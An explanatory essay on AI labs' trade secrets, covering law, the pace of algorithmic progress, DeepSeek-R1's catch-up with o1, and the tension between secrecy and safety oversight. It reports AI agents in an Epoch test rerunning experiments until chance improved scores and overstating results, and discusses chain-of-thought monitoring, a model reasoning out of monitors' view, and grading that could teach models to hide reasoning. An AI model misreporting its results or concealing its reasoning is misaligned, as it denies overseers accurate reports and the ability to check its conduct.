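The law also limits what a lab can forbid its staff to say. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay and working conditions, and that can include posts on social media. California also prohibits employers from stopping employees disclosing their working conditions, though that law doesn't entitle employees to reveal trade secrets. A complaint about working conditions can also reveal confidential information. For example, "Third weekend in the office because the big run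 keeps crashing" reveals that a large training run is under way and going badly. A lab can teach people to complain about the weekends without mentioning the run, but a rule against discussing work at all would probably be unlawful. Rules on what staff can say also need an exception for whistleblowers, and OpenAI (2026) has published its policy on protected disclosures.

Recent cases suggest that courts will punish copying but do little about what people remember. Linwei Ding was convicted of theft for copying Google's documents and is appealing. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching xAI's staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit, writing that it "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", but allowed xAI to try again (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*,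 2026).

xAI amended its complaint and lost again on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin held that asking a new employee to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. This time she ended the case for good, calling further changes to the complaint "futile" (The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026)). The litigator Sarah Tishler explained in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* that xAI had to show that OpenAI had received and used the secrets. Hiring people who might have taken them wasn't enough.

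The ruling doesn't make it lawful for a recruit to hand over a former employer's secrets. Counihan and colleagues advise companies to have new staff confirm that they haven't brought any. xAI separately sued a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. But knowledge that a recruit passes on in conversation is hard to detect, let alone prove in court.

Suing also reveals information. A company has to describe its secret well enough for a judge to assess the claim. It can ask to file the details under seal, but the public complaint still shows what it considers valuable and which employees have left. In xAI's case, a public court order records that eight of its employees left for OpenAI at around the same time.

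## How long does an algorithmic secret last, and what is it worth?

Reviews, contracts and lawsuits can delay a rival, but they rarely stop one for good. The value of the delay depends on how soon rivals would have found the method anyway and how much the method saves whoever has it. Researchers have often estimated the average pace of progress in AI methods, but there is very little evidence about how long any single secret lasts.

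### The pace of algorithmic progress

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That period ended before reasoning models arrived, and newer estimates differ widely.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. The researchers estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given point on the scale falls sixfold a year. That estimate depends on how much a model gains from extra compute alone, which they could measure only for three generations of Meta's Llama models. Two generations implied a fall of four- or fivefold a year, and the third implied twentyfold. Their full range runs from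 no progress to fiftyfold a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year. It gives half the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of running open models, the same kind of evidence that *The Price of Progress* used to get threefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability, which is closer to a rival's position. By this measure, the requirement falls 60-fold a year. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought this estimate was too high for several reasons, but also thought a threefold annual fall was too low for a developer who is catching up. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, and estimates based on pre-training alone leave that out.

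| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute at the frontier | 6× | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | Least compute to match an existing capability | 60× | 2 months |

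Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what is called "algorithmic progress" might come from better data. If so, a lab that guards its training code but lets staff talk freely about how it chooses and cleans its data may be protecting the less valuable secret.

Algorithmic progress is also less even than an average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla finding about balancing model size and data. The gains also depended heavily on scale. For very small models, the innovations tested improved efficiency only about eightfold in total, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade. The same secret can therefore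 be worth far more to a rival with a huge data centre than to a university group.

### Turning a lead into a saving

A lead in months converts into a saving in compute with a short formula:

saving factor = (yearly fall in compute)^(months of lead ÷ 12)

| Lead | At 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 60 |

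If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a lab that is six months ahead can do for $1 billion what would cost a rival $1.7 billion. That lead covers everything the lab knows, and one insight is usually a small part of it. A method that cuts compute by 20% is worth about two and a half months of progress at that rate, or one and a half months if requirements fall sixfold a year.

Protecting a secret is worth less than the secret itself, because rivals may find it anyway. Suppose a leak would give a rival the 20% method after one month, and without a leak the rival would discover it after six. Secrecy then delays the rival by five months. Suppose also that the rival starts one big training run a year, at a random time, and that a run costing $1 billion with the method would cost $1.25 billion without it. If the run starts during those five months, secrecy costs the rival $250 million;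 otherwise it costs nothing. The chance that the run starts in that period is 5/12, so the average cost to the rival is about $104 million.

The calculation covers a single run, but an insight can improve many models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with stolen weights, which are useful immediately but give the thief only one model. In their example, a rival that learned early of reinforcement learning from human feedback could have improved every language model it trained afterward.

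### How much is "secret sauce"?

A lab's secrets matter less if its lead comes mostly from having more chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

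log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + company + model

The period term measures progress shared by all developers. The company term is the "secret sauce", a developer's average advantage over small developers after allowing for compute and date. The last term is whatever remains unexplained about a particular model. In the equation, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

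Company effects explained 14% to 18% of the differences in performance, but among the best models, compute explained 80% to 90%. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the study period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the end, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 18. Progress shared across companies doubled the odds, and OpenAI's company-specific advantage over Meta raised them by only about a third.

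Proprietary methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, with company-specific effects and shared progress contributing about equally. A leak might therefore be more useful for making a fairly good model with little compute than for reaching the frontier.

The results from Mertens and colleagues do not establish that frontier secrets are nearly worthless. They had to use outside estimates of the compute behind the big closed models, although scale still mattered most when they excluded those models. Their equation implies that OpenAI used compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers, but the margin of error is so wide that the true advantage could be zero or enormous. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain.

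The company term is also an average over more than two years. If a lab has a trick for six months before everyone else copies it, most of the benefit will show up in the other terms. Some secrets may count as scale, since a lab needs to keep a huge training run stable to make good use of its chips. Mertens and colleagues also excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. The excluded models include OpenAI's o1, probably the best-known proprietary breakthrough of the period. Adding the ten excluded models made progress at the frontier look less dependent on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

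### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It reported that the full model solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, with one attempt at each, and that GPT-4o solved 12%.

The announcement disclosed the general method. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more training and more time to think. OpenAI also published several complete chains of thought, in which o1 tried an idea, noticed a mistake and started again.

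OpenAI withheld the learning algorithm, the practice problems and its method of scoring answers. The graphs had no numbers on their compute axes. Customers saw only a summary of each chain of thought, and OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason. It also warned users who tried to make the model reveal the full text.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days later, on 20 November. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, came out on 20 January 2025 with downloadable weights and a paper on the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts R1's lag as 130 days.

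The core of the method was simple. DeepSeek gave its base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right in the required format. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the algorithm compared each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right ones. An experimental version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason only through this training, improved from 16% to 71% on the same mathematics competition.

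There are four plausible explanations for DeepSeek's speed:

**Independent work.** DeepSeek had published the group-comparison algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, and had a strong model to apply the algorithm to. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* puts DeepSeek's V3 within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024, on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. Ten weeks is very little time to build a reasoning model from nothing, so DeepSeek had probably done much of the groundwork already.

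DeepSeek credits o1 in its R1 paper with being the first to show the benefit of longer chains of thought. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similarly simple method on the same day as R1. Their work shows that capable labs needed little more than the knowledge that this approach was worth a large investment. It doesn't show that the idea would have surfaced without o1, since both companies had seen it.

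OpenAI's announcement of o1 correctly pointed to reinforcement learning, but other published clues were misleading. A 2023 OpenAI paper had reported good results from grading each step of a solution, and many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on step-by-step grading or on searching through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek tried both and reported that it couldn't make either work well.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that its training data included web pages with answers written by those models. Such text could have improved the base model, but it doesn't explain R1-Zero's improvement, which came from the model's own attempts. Academic groups soon reproduced the basic effect in much smaller models.

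The existence proof and DeepSeek's own preparation therefore seem to explain most of what happened. It's harder to say how much o1 sped things up, because nobody knows when DeepSeek would have made the same investment without it.

The 130 days also understate how long OpenAI kept its secret, because they count from the product's launch. In November 2023, news reports described a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI called Q*. If that was an early version of the same work, the lead over DeepSeek lasted at least 14 months, more than half of them before the launch.

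Ho and colleagues' capability scale gives a rough idea of what the insight was worth. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28, a difference of 0.51. In their model, gaining that much from scale alone would take about 21 times the training compute (e^(0.51 ÷ 0.168), where 0.168 is their estimate of how much capability extra compute adds). That equals about 20 months of progress at their rate of sixfold a year. Estimates based on different Llama generations put the multiplier anywhere from 13 to 70, and the comparison ignores the extra compute that o1 uses in training and in answering each question. Even so, the insight was clearly worth far more than a 20% saving, and a well-prepared rival matched it about four months after it became visible.

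DeepSeek was also a well-equipped rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that its widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 left out earlier research and experiments, and that analysts estimate its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

### What the open-weight lag measures

R1 was an open-weight model, and people often use the lag of such models behind closed ones as a rough guide to how long a lab's advantage lasts. Raschka measures this lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

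Other measurements give longer lags. On its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some open models may be better prepared for the public tests.

None of these figures measures leakage. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December. It grew because Moonshot's score stayed the same as time passed, not because anyone had become better at keeping secrets. Raschka points out that closed labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

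A rival can keep the lag short without obtaining any secret method, through independent discovery, published research or training on a closed model's answers. It can also stay far behind despite serious leaks if it lacks the chips to use what it has learned. The lag combines hundreds of methods into one number, so a developer can be three months behind overall but ahead on a particular technique.

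Moonshot credits its own architecture for the strength of its earlier K3 model and denies copying existing models. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese commentator She Zongming defends the company, arguing that K3.1 Pro improved even after American labs had strengthened their defences against copying. This is some evidence for Moonshot's claim, but it is weaker because outsiders don't know how well those defences worked.

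### How far does a hint get you?

DeepSeek's engineers quickly turned a general idea into a working model, but less skilled engineers might not have managed it. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether AI agents could reinvent a training method that human researchers had found. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

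The human method came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper that neither model had seen. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model using only the score for each attempt. The new method also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, to help the model learn which parts of its attempt went wrong.

Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its version slowed training. Its improvement seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

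Newer models did better because they already knew of the method, though they still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but it still fell short of the original result.

A published paper contains much more than a rumour or an overheard remark, so this result suggests that a hint alone may be worth little to someone who can't carry out the work. But the test covered one method and measured AI agents with a limited budget. A team of experienced engineers with the same paper would probably have done better.

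Writers on nuclear history make a similar argument about tacit knowledge. The Nth Country Experiment couldn't fully test that argument because nobody built the bomb. In AI, tacit knowledge includes judging whether a bad result means that the idea is wrong or that the code has a bug. Fable 5.1 had to make that judgement when its experiments failed, and it abandoned a method that works.

Much of an AI lab's practical skill leaves traces in code, settings and records of failed runs, which are easier to copy than a machinist's manual skill. A rival that gets these along with the idea needs less skill of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that someone who can't use a stolen recipe may still sell it to someone who can. Tacit knowledge therefore protects a lab best against weak rivals, and much less against another frontier lab whose engineers have solved similar problems.

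AI agents may also be making hints more valuable by reducing the work needed to follow them up. In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original researchers finish.

Tao was writing about mathematics, where software can often check a finished proof easily. A new training method is harder to check because it may work on a small model and fail on a large one, so a rival can spend months and a great deal of computing power testing a rumour. Rumours are therefore most dangerous to a lab when they concern methods whose value can be established in small, cheap experiments.

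## What does secrecy cost research, safety and public oversight?

A lab that keeps a method secret gets most of the benefit, but some of the harm falls on other people. Outside scientists can't build on the method, safety researchers can't check it, and governments have less warning of coming developments. Secrecy can also help outsiders if it stops a dangerous ability from spreading or gives a careful developer time to take precautions.

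### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that labs should protect their methods from foreign states years before their weights need the same protection. Stolen weights will matter most when models are far more capable, but he thought researchers were already inventing the techniques that later systems would depend on. He also thought that protecting these techniques would eventually require government help.

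He compared the stakes with American limits on chip exports, which he guessed had raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold. He also assumed that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.2 a year. On those figures, leaking one year's progress would cancel out the export controls. He thought well-kept secrets could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, or two to four years of progress at that rate.

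That larger claim assumes a rival without leaks would fall years behind. The assumption looks too strong, because DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after o1's launch, apparently using its own groundwork and the knowledge that the approach worked. Aschenbrenner could reply that Chinese labs have kept up because American ones leak, which he considered the most likely way for them to stay competitive. The short lag can't show which explanation is right, because leaks and independent discovery would both produce it.

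Critics object that strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner answered that a country is better off keeping 90% of its normal progress than losing all of it to theft. But this compares a good outcome with strict security to the worst outcome without it. Suppose leaks would give rivals 40% of a country's progress, and tighter security would halve that to 20% while slowing research by 10%. The country would keep 60% of its normal progress without the extra security and 72% with it (0.9 × 0.8). If security slowed research by 30%, the country would keep only 56%, less than without the extra security. Nobody has measured how much security reduces leaks or slows research at an AI lab, and historians can't say how much compartmentalization delayed the Manhattan Project.

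Another argument for secrecy applies whichever country leads. A method that saves compute lets more groups build a given capability, including a dangerous one, and can let them do so without crossing the compute thresholds used in regulation. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the law won't cover a developer that trains nothing larger. Publishing efficient methods makes this happen sooner. The concern applies mainly to methods that work with few chips, since a small group can't use a method for stabilising an enormous training run.

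### The case for open research

Google published the transformer, and its competitors built their products on it. If each had needed to invent its own equivalent, progress would have been slower and labs would have duplicated much of the work. The waste is even clearer with failed experiments. If five labs each spend $20 million learning that the same idea doesn't work, sharing the first result would have saved the other four a total of $80 million. But the first lab to publish helps four competitors and may get nothing in return.

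Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Benjamin and Lawrence could correct the estimates of GPT-5.5's size because they had access to the code and questions behind them. Inside a lab, fewer people can catch a similar error, and some of them may depend on the result.

Secrecy can also drive away staff. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* says that Miles Brundage gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving OpenAI. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Both were criticising a former employer, but they had held different jobs there and made similar complaints.

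In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he worried that sharing science and code, and possibly information about capabilities, would tighten the race to build advanced AI. The winner might then be whoever skipped any safety measure that caused a delay. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was more clearly good.

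Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead and needs four months to make its system safe. It can do that work and still finish first. If publication shrinks its lead to two months, it has to choose between cutting the work short and letting a less careful rival win. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a lead of one or two years leaves room for safety, unlike a lead of one or two months.

Both arguments hold only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety rather than to get further ahead, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing unless it discloses something about its work. A closer race may also reduce the chance that one company or country monopolises the technology, which some people fear more than an accident.

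American policy on academic research has favoured openness since 1985. President Reagan ordered in National Security Decision Directive 189 that the results of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it. Three years earlier, a National Academy of Sciences panel had found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication.

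The directive protects scientists from vague restrictions by requiring officials who want secrecy to go through a formal process. But it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, so it doesn't require companies to publish. The panel's evidence is also a poor guide to AI because, according to Aschenbrenner, nearly all frontier progress now happens inside companies. Keeping university research open is still worthwhile, but it won't tell the public much about how the leading labs train their models.

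### When a safety finding reveals a method

Bostrom's distinction between safety techniques and other science is hard to maintain in practice, because safety researchers study how a model behaves and why, and the reason is often something in its training.

OpenAI's Astra model is a good example. A developer can monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes a 2025 position paper in which around forty researchers from several labs and other organisations asked developers to test how well this monitoring works and publish the results. Soon after Astra's launch, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

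This safety warning also gave a clue about the model's design. A model that solves hard problems while writing little must do more of its reasoning in internal calculations. It might be larger, its training might reward brevity, or its architecture might let it repeat calculations before producing any text. Reports soon suggested that OpenAI had deliberately accepted less visibility into the model's reasoning in return for better performance. The company hasn't confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

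Pachocki's worry is reasonable. If rivals believe that a hard-to-monitor design gave OpenAI an advantage, the safety warning about it also becomes evidence that the design works. Keeping quiet would do harm too, because customers, regulators and other labs would go on relying on a safeguard that had become weaker.

OpenAI faced a similar choice when it discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Such grading could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader while hiding what it is actually doing. OpenAI couldn't explain the problem without disclosing something about how it trains its models. It published an analysis, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, after discussions with OpenAI staff.

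A lab can share safety work without revealing its training methods by releasing only part of the work. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets OpenAI uses to test how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, along with code for calculating the score. Other labs can run the tests without learning how OpenAI trains its models. But outsiders who see only a summary of a model's reasoning, as o1's customers did, can't properly repeat OpenAI's own measurements.

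A lab can also describe what went wrong and how serious it was without giving the cause. Customers can act on that information, but another lab trying to avoid the same mistake usually needs to know the cause, which is the part most likely to reveal a method.

### What trusted reviewers may see and say

The other way is to let a few outsiders see everything relevant and publish their conclusions. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Ten days later Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

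Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can read raw chains of thought and use at least one model that exists only inside the company. OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

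Transluce can't publish any results about the internal-only models, so the public will learn only about systems it can already use. The findings most relevant to OpenAI's capability timeline will stay with the company and the committee.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule is useful because a refusal on a named question gives readers some evidence even when the answer stays secret.

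Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but said it fell short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed. Even these limited arrangements reveal a little to competitors, who now know about OpenAI's "largest reinforcement learning run to date" because OpenAI announced that METR would look for misbehaviour in it.

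### The October 2026 dismissals

Just before signing these agreements, OpenAI fired three of its safety staff over how they handled information. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on 1 October. The three were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on that investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

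OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR.

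The researchers published their own account on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story about a new and less monitorable design to *The Information*, a technology news site. Each also answers a separate allegation:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, in speech only, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its policies while the investigation went on.
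- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that senior people knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- **Wang** says she had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. It failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

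These accounts are detailed, but they come from people defending themselves, and OpenAI has published no evidence that would let anyone check them. Outsiders don't know which documents were involved, who received them or what the written rules said at the time. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* (2026) relays a BBC report that some of the information included an outside organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models, but that doesn't establish whether the researchers had permission to share it. The researchers also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

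The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI chose METR as one of its assessors in November. They also feared that colleagues would become afraid to talk to outside experts. This is much harder to observe, because an employee who decides not to send an email leaves no record.

Balesni's work shows that labs can't agree to avoid a type of design without discussing designs, so their staff have to share some information about the subject they most want to keep secret. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Unlike a list of forbidden subjects, rules about who approves a disclosure and who may receive it don't reveal what the company is keeping secret.

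The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz summarises Aschenbrenner's claim that he had given the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the document he supposedly leaked contained nothing confidential. If he is right, OpenAI used its secrecy rules against an employee who wanted its secrets better protected.

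### Whistleblower and disclosure laws

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

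Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praises the law's internal reporting channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights, but finds its protections inadequate. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger must rely on more general laws.

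The act probably wouldn't have protected the three researchers' contacts with outside organisations. METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, and the researchers describe those contacts as ordinary work, not reports of a catastrophic danger. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no whistleblower section of its own. In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and those who sign agree not to retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities.

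All three sets of rules also require developers to disclose information about safety, and all three let them hold some back:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and similar reports | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks |
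| What officials get | Incident reports, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours | A full report on each model, including a general account of its design and training |
| What a company may remove from the public version | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar details, including trade secrets | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

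The New York act takes effect in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California law and a newer one in Illinois.

California requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, Glassman explains in *California's SB 53*, so an investigator can check later whether a "trade secret" was really an embarrassing test result. But at the time of publication, the company decides what to remove, and readers have little besides its explanation to judge by.

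California officials see more than the public does. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months. This is one of the few rules that cover systems that are not on sale. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state will instead publish an annual summary of incidents without company names, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes. Since there are only a few large developers, anyone who follows the news could probably match a detailed description to a company, so the state may have to keep the summary vague.

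These disclosures mostly come from the developers themselves. California has also created a system of state-approved auditors, but no lab has to use it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September the governor ordered officials to recommend whether independent verification should become mandatory.

### Judging timelines from outside

AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that the gap between labs' products and their unreleased models could grow, because a company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason not to sell that model to competitors. Legislators have no way of knowing how large the gap is, so they may think they have two years to write a law when they have much less.

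AI Frontiers called for the US government to require more information about internal models and to test them earlier in development. It also said that the gap between internal and public models gives society time to prepare, as Anthropic's early release of Mythos to partners did. But the public can use that time only if it knows the model exists.

The labs have begun to publish a measure that would help. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text:

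perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gives to the correct next token

"Typical" here means the geometric mean. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A model with lower perplexity predicts the text better.

OpenAI had already released perplexity figures for its models over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". On 4 December Anthropic published its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. There, co-founder Jared Kaplan offered to work with other labs but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity might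 not control the more worrying improvements.

Perplexity figures can also reveal that a lab has found better methods or data. Suppose that ten times as much compute normally lowers perplexity by 10%, and a lab reports a fall from 6.0 to 4.86. Scale alone would have required a hundredfold increase in compute (6.0 × 0.9 × 0.9). If satellite images and company accounts suggest that the lab's compute grew only tenfold, a rival can infer that better methods or data helped as much as another tenfold increase in compute would have. The rival then has reason to look for those improvements, even though it doesn't know what they are.

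Sharing capability figures might even make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) modelled teams that could skimp on safety to finish first, and found that the danger rose as the teams learned more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take risks. However, the model didn't include agreed limits. If labs commit to stopping at a certain capability level, each needs to know how close the others are to that level before it can trust them to stop.

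Outside audits are supposed to supply some of that trust. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work without settled standards to check against.

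### Inference as verification

Governments that sign an agreement to limit AI could check on each other using some of the traces that rivals use. In their 1972 nuclear arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of verification, or obstruct them through deliberate concealment. A similar clause on AI might prohibit some of the measures a lab would take to hide its buildings from competitors.

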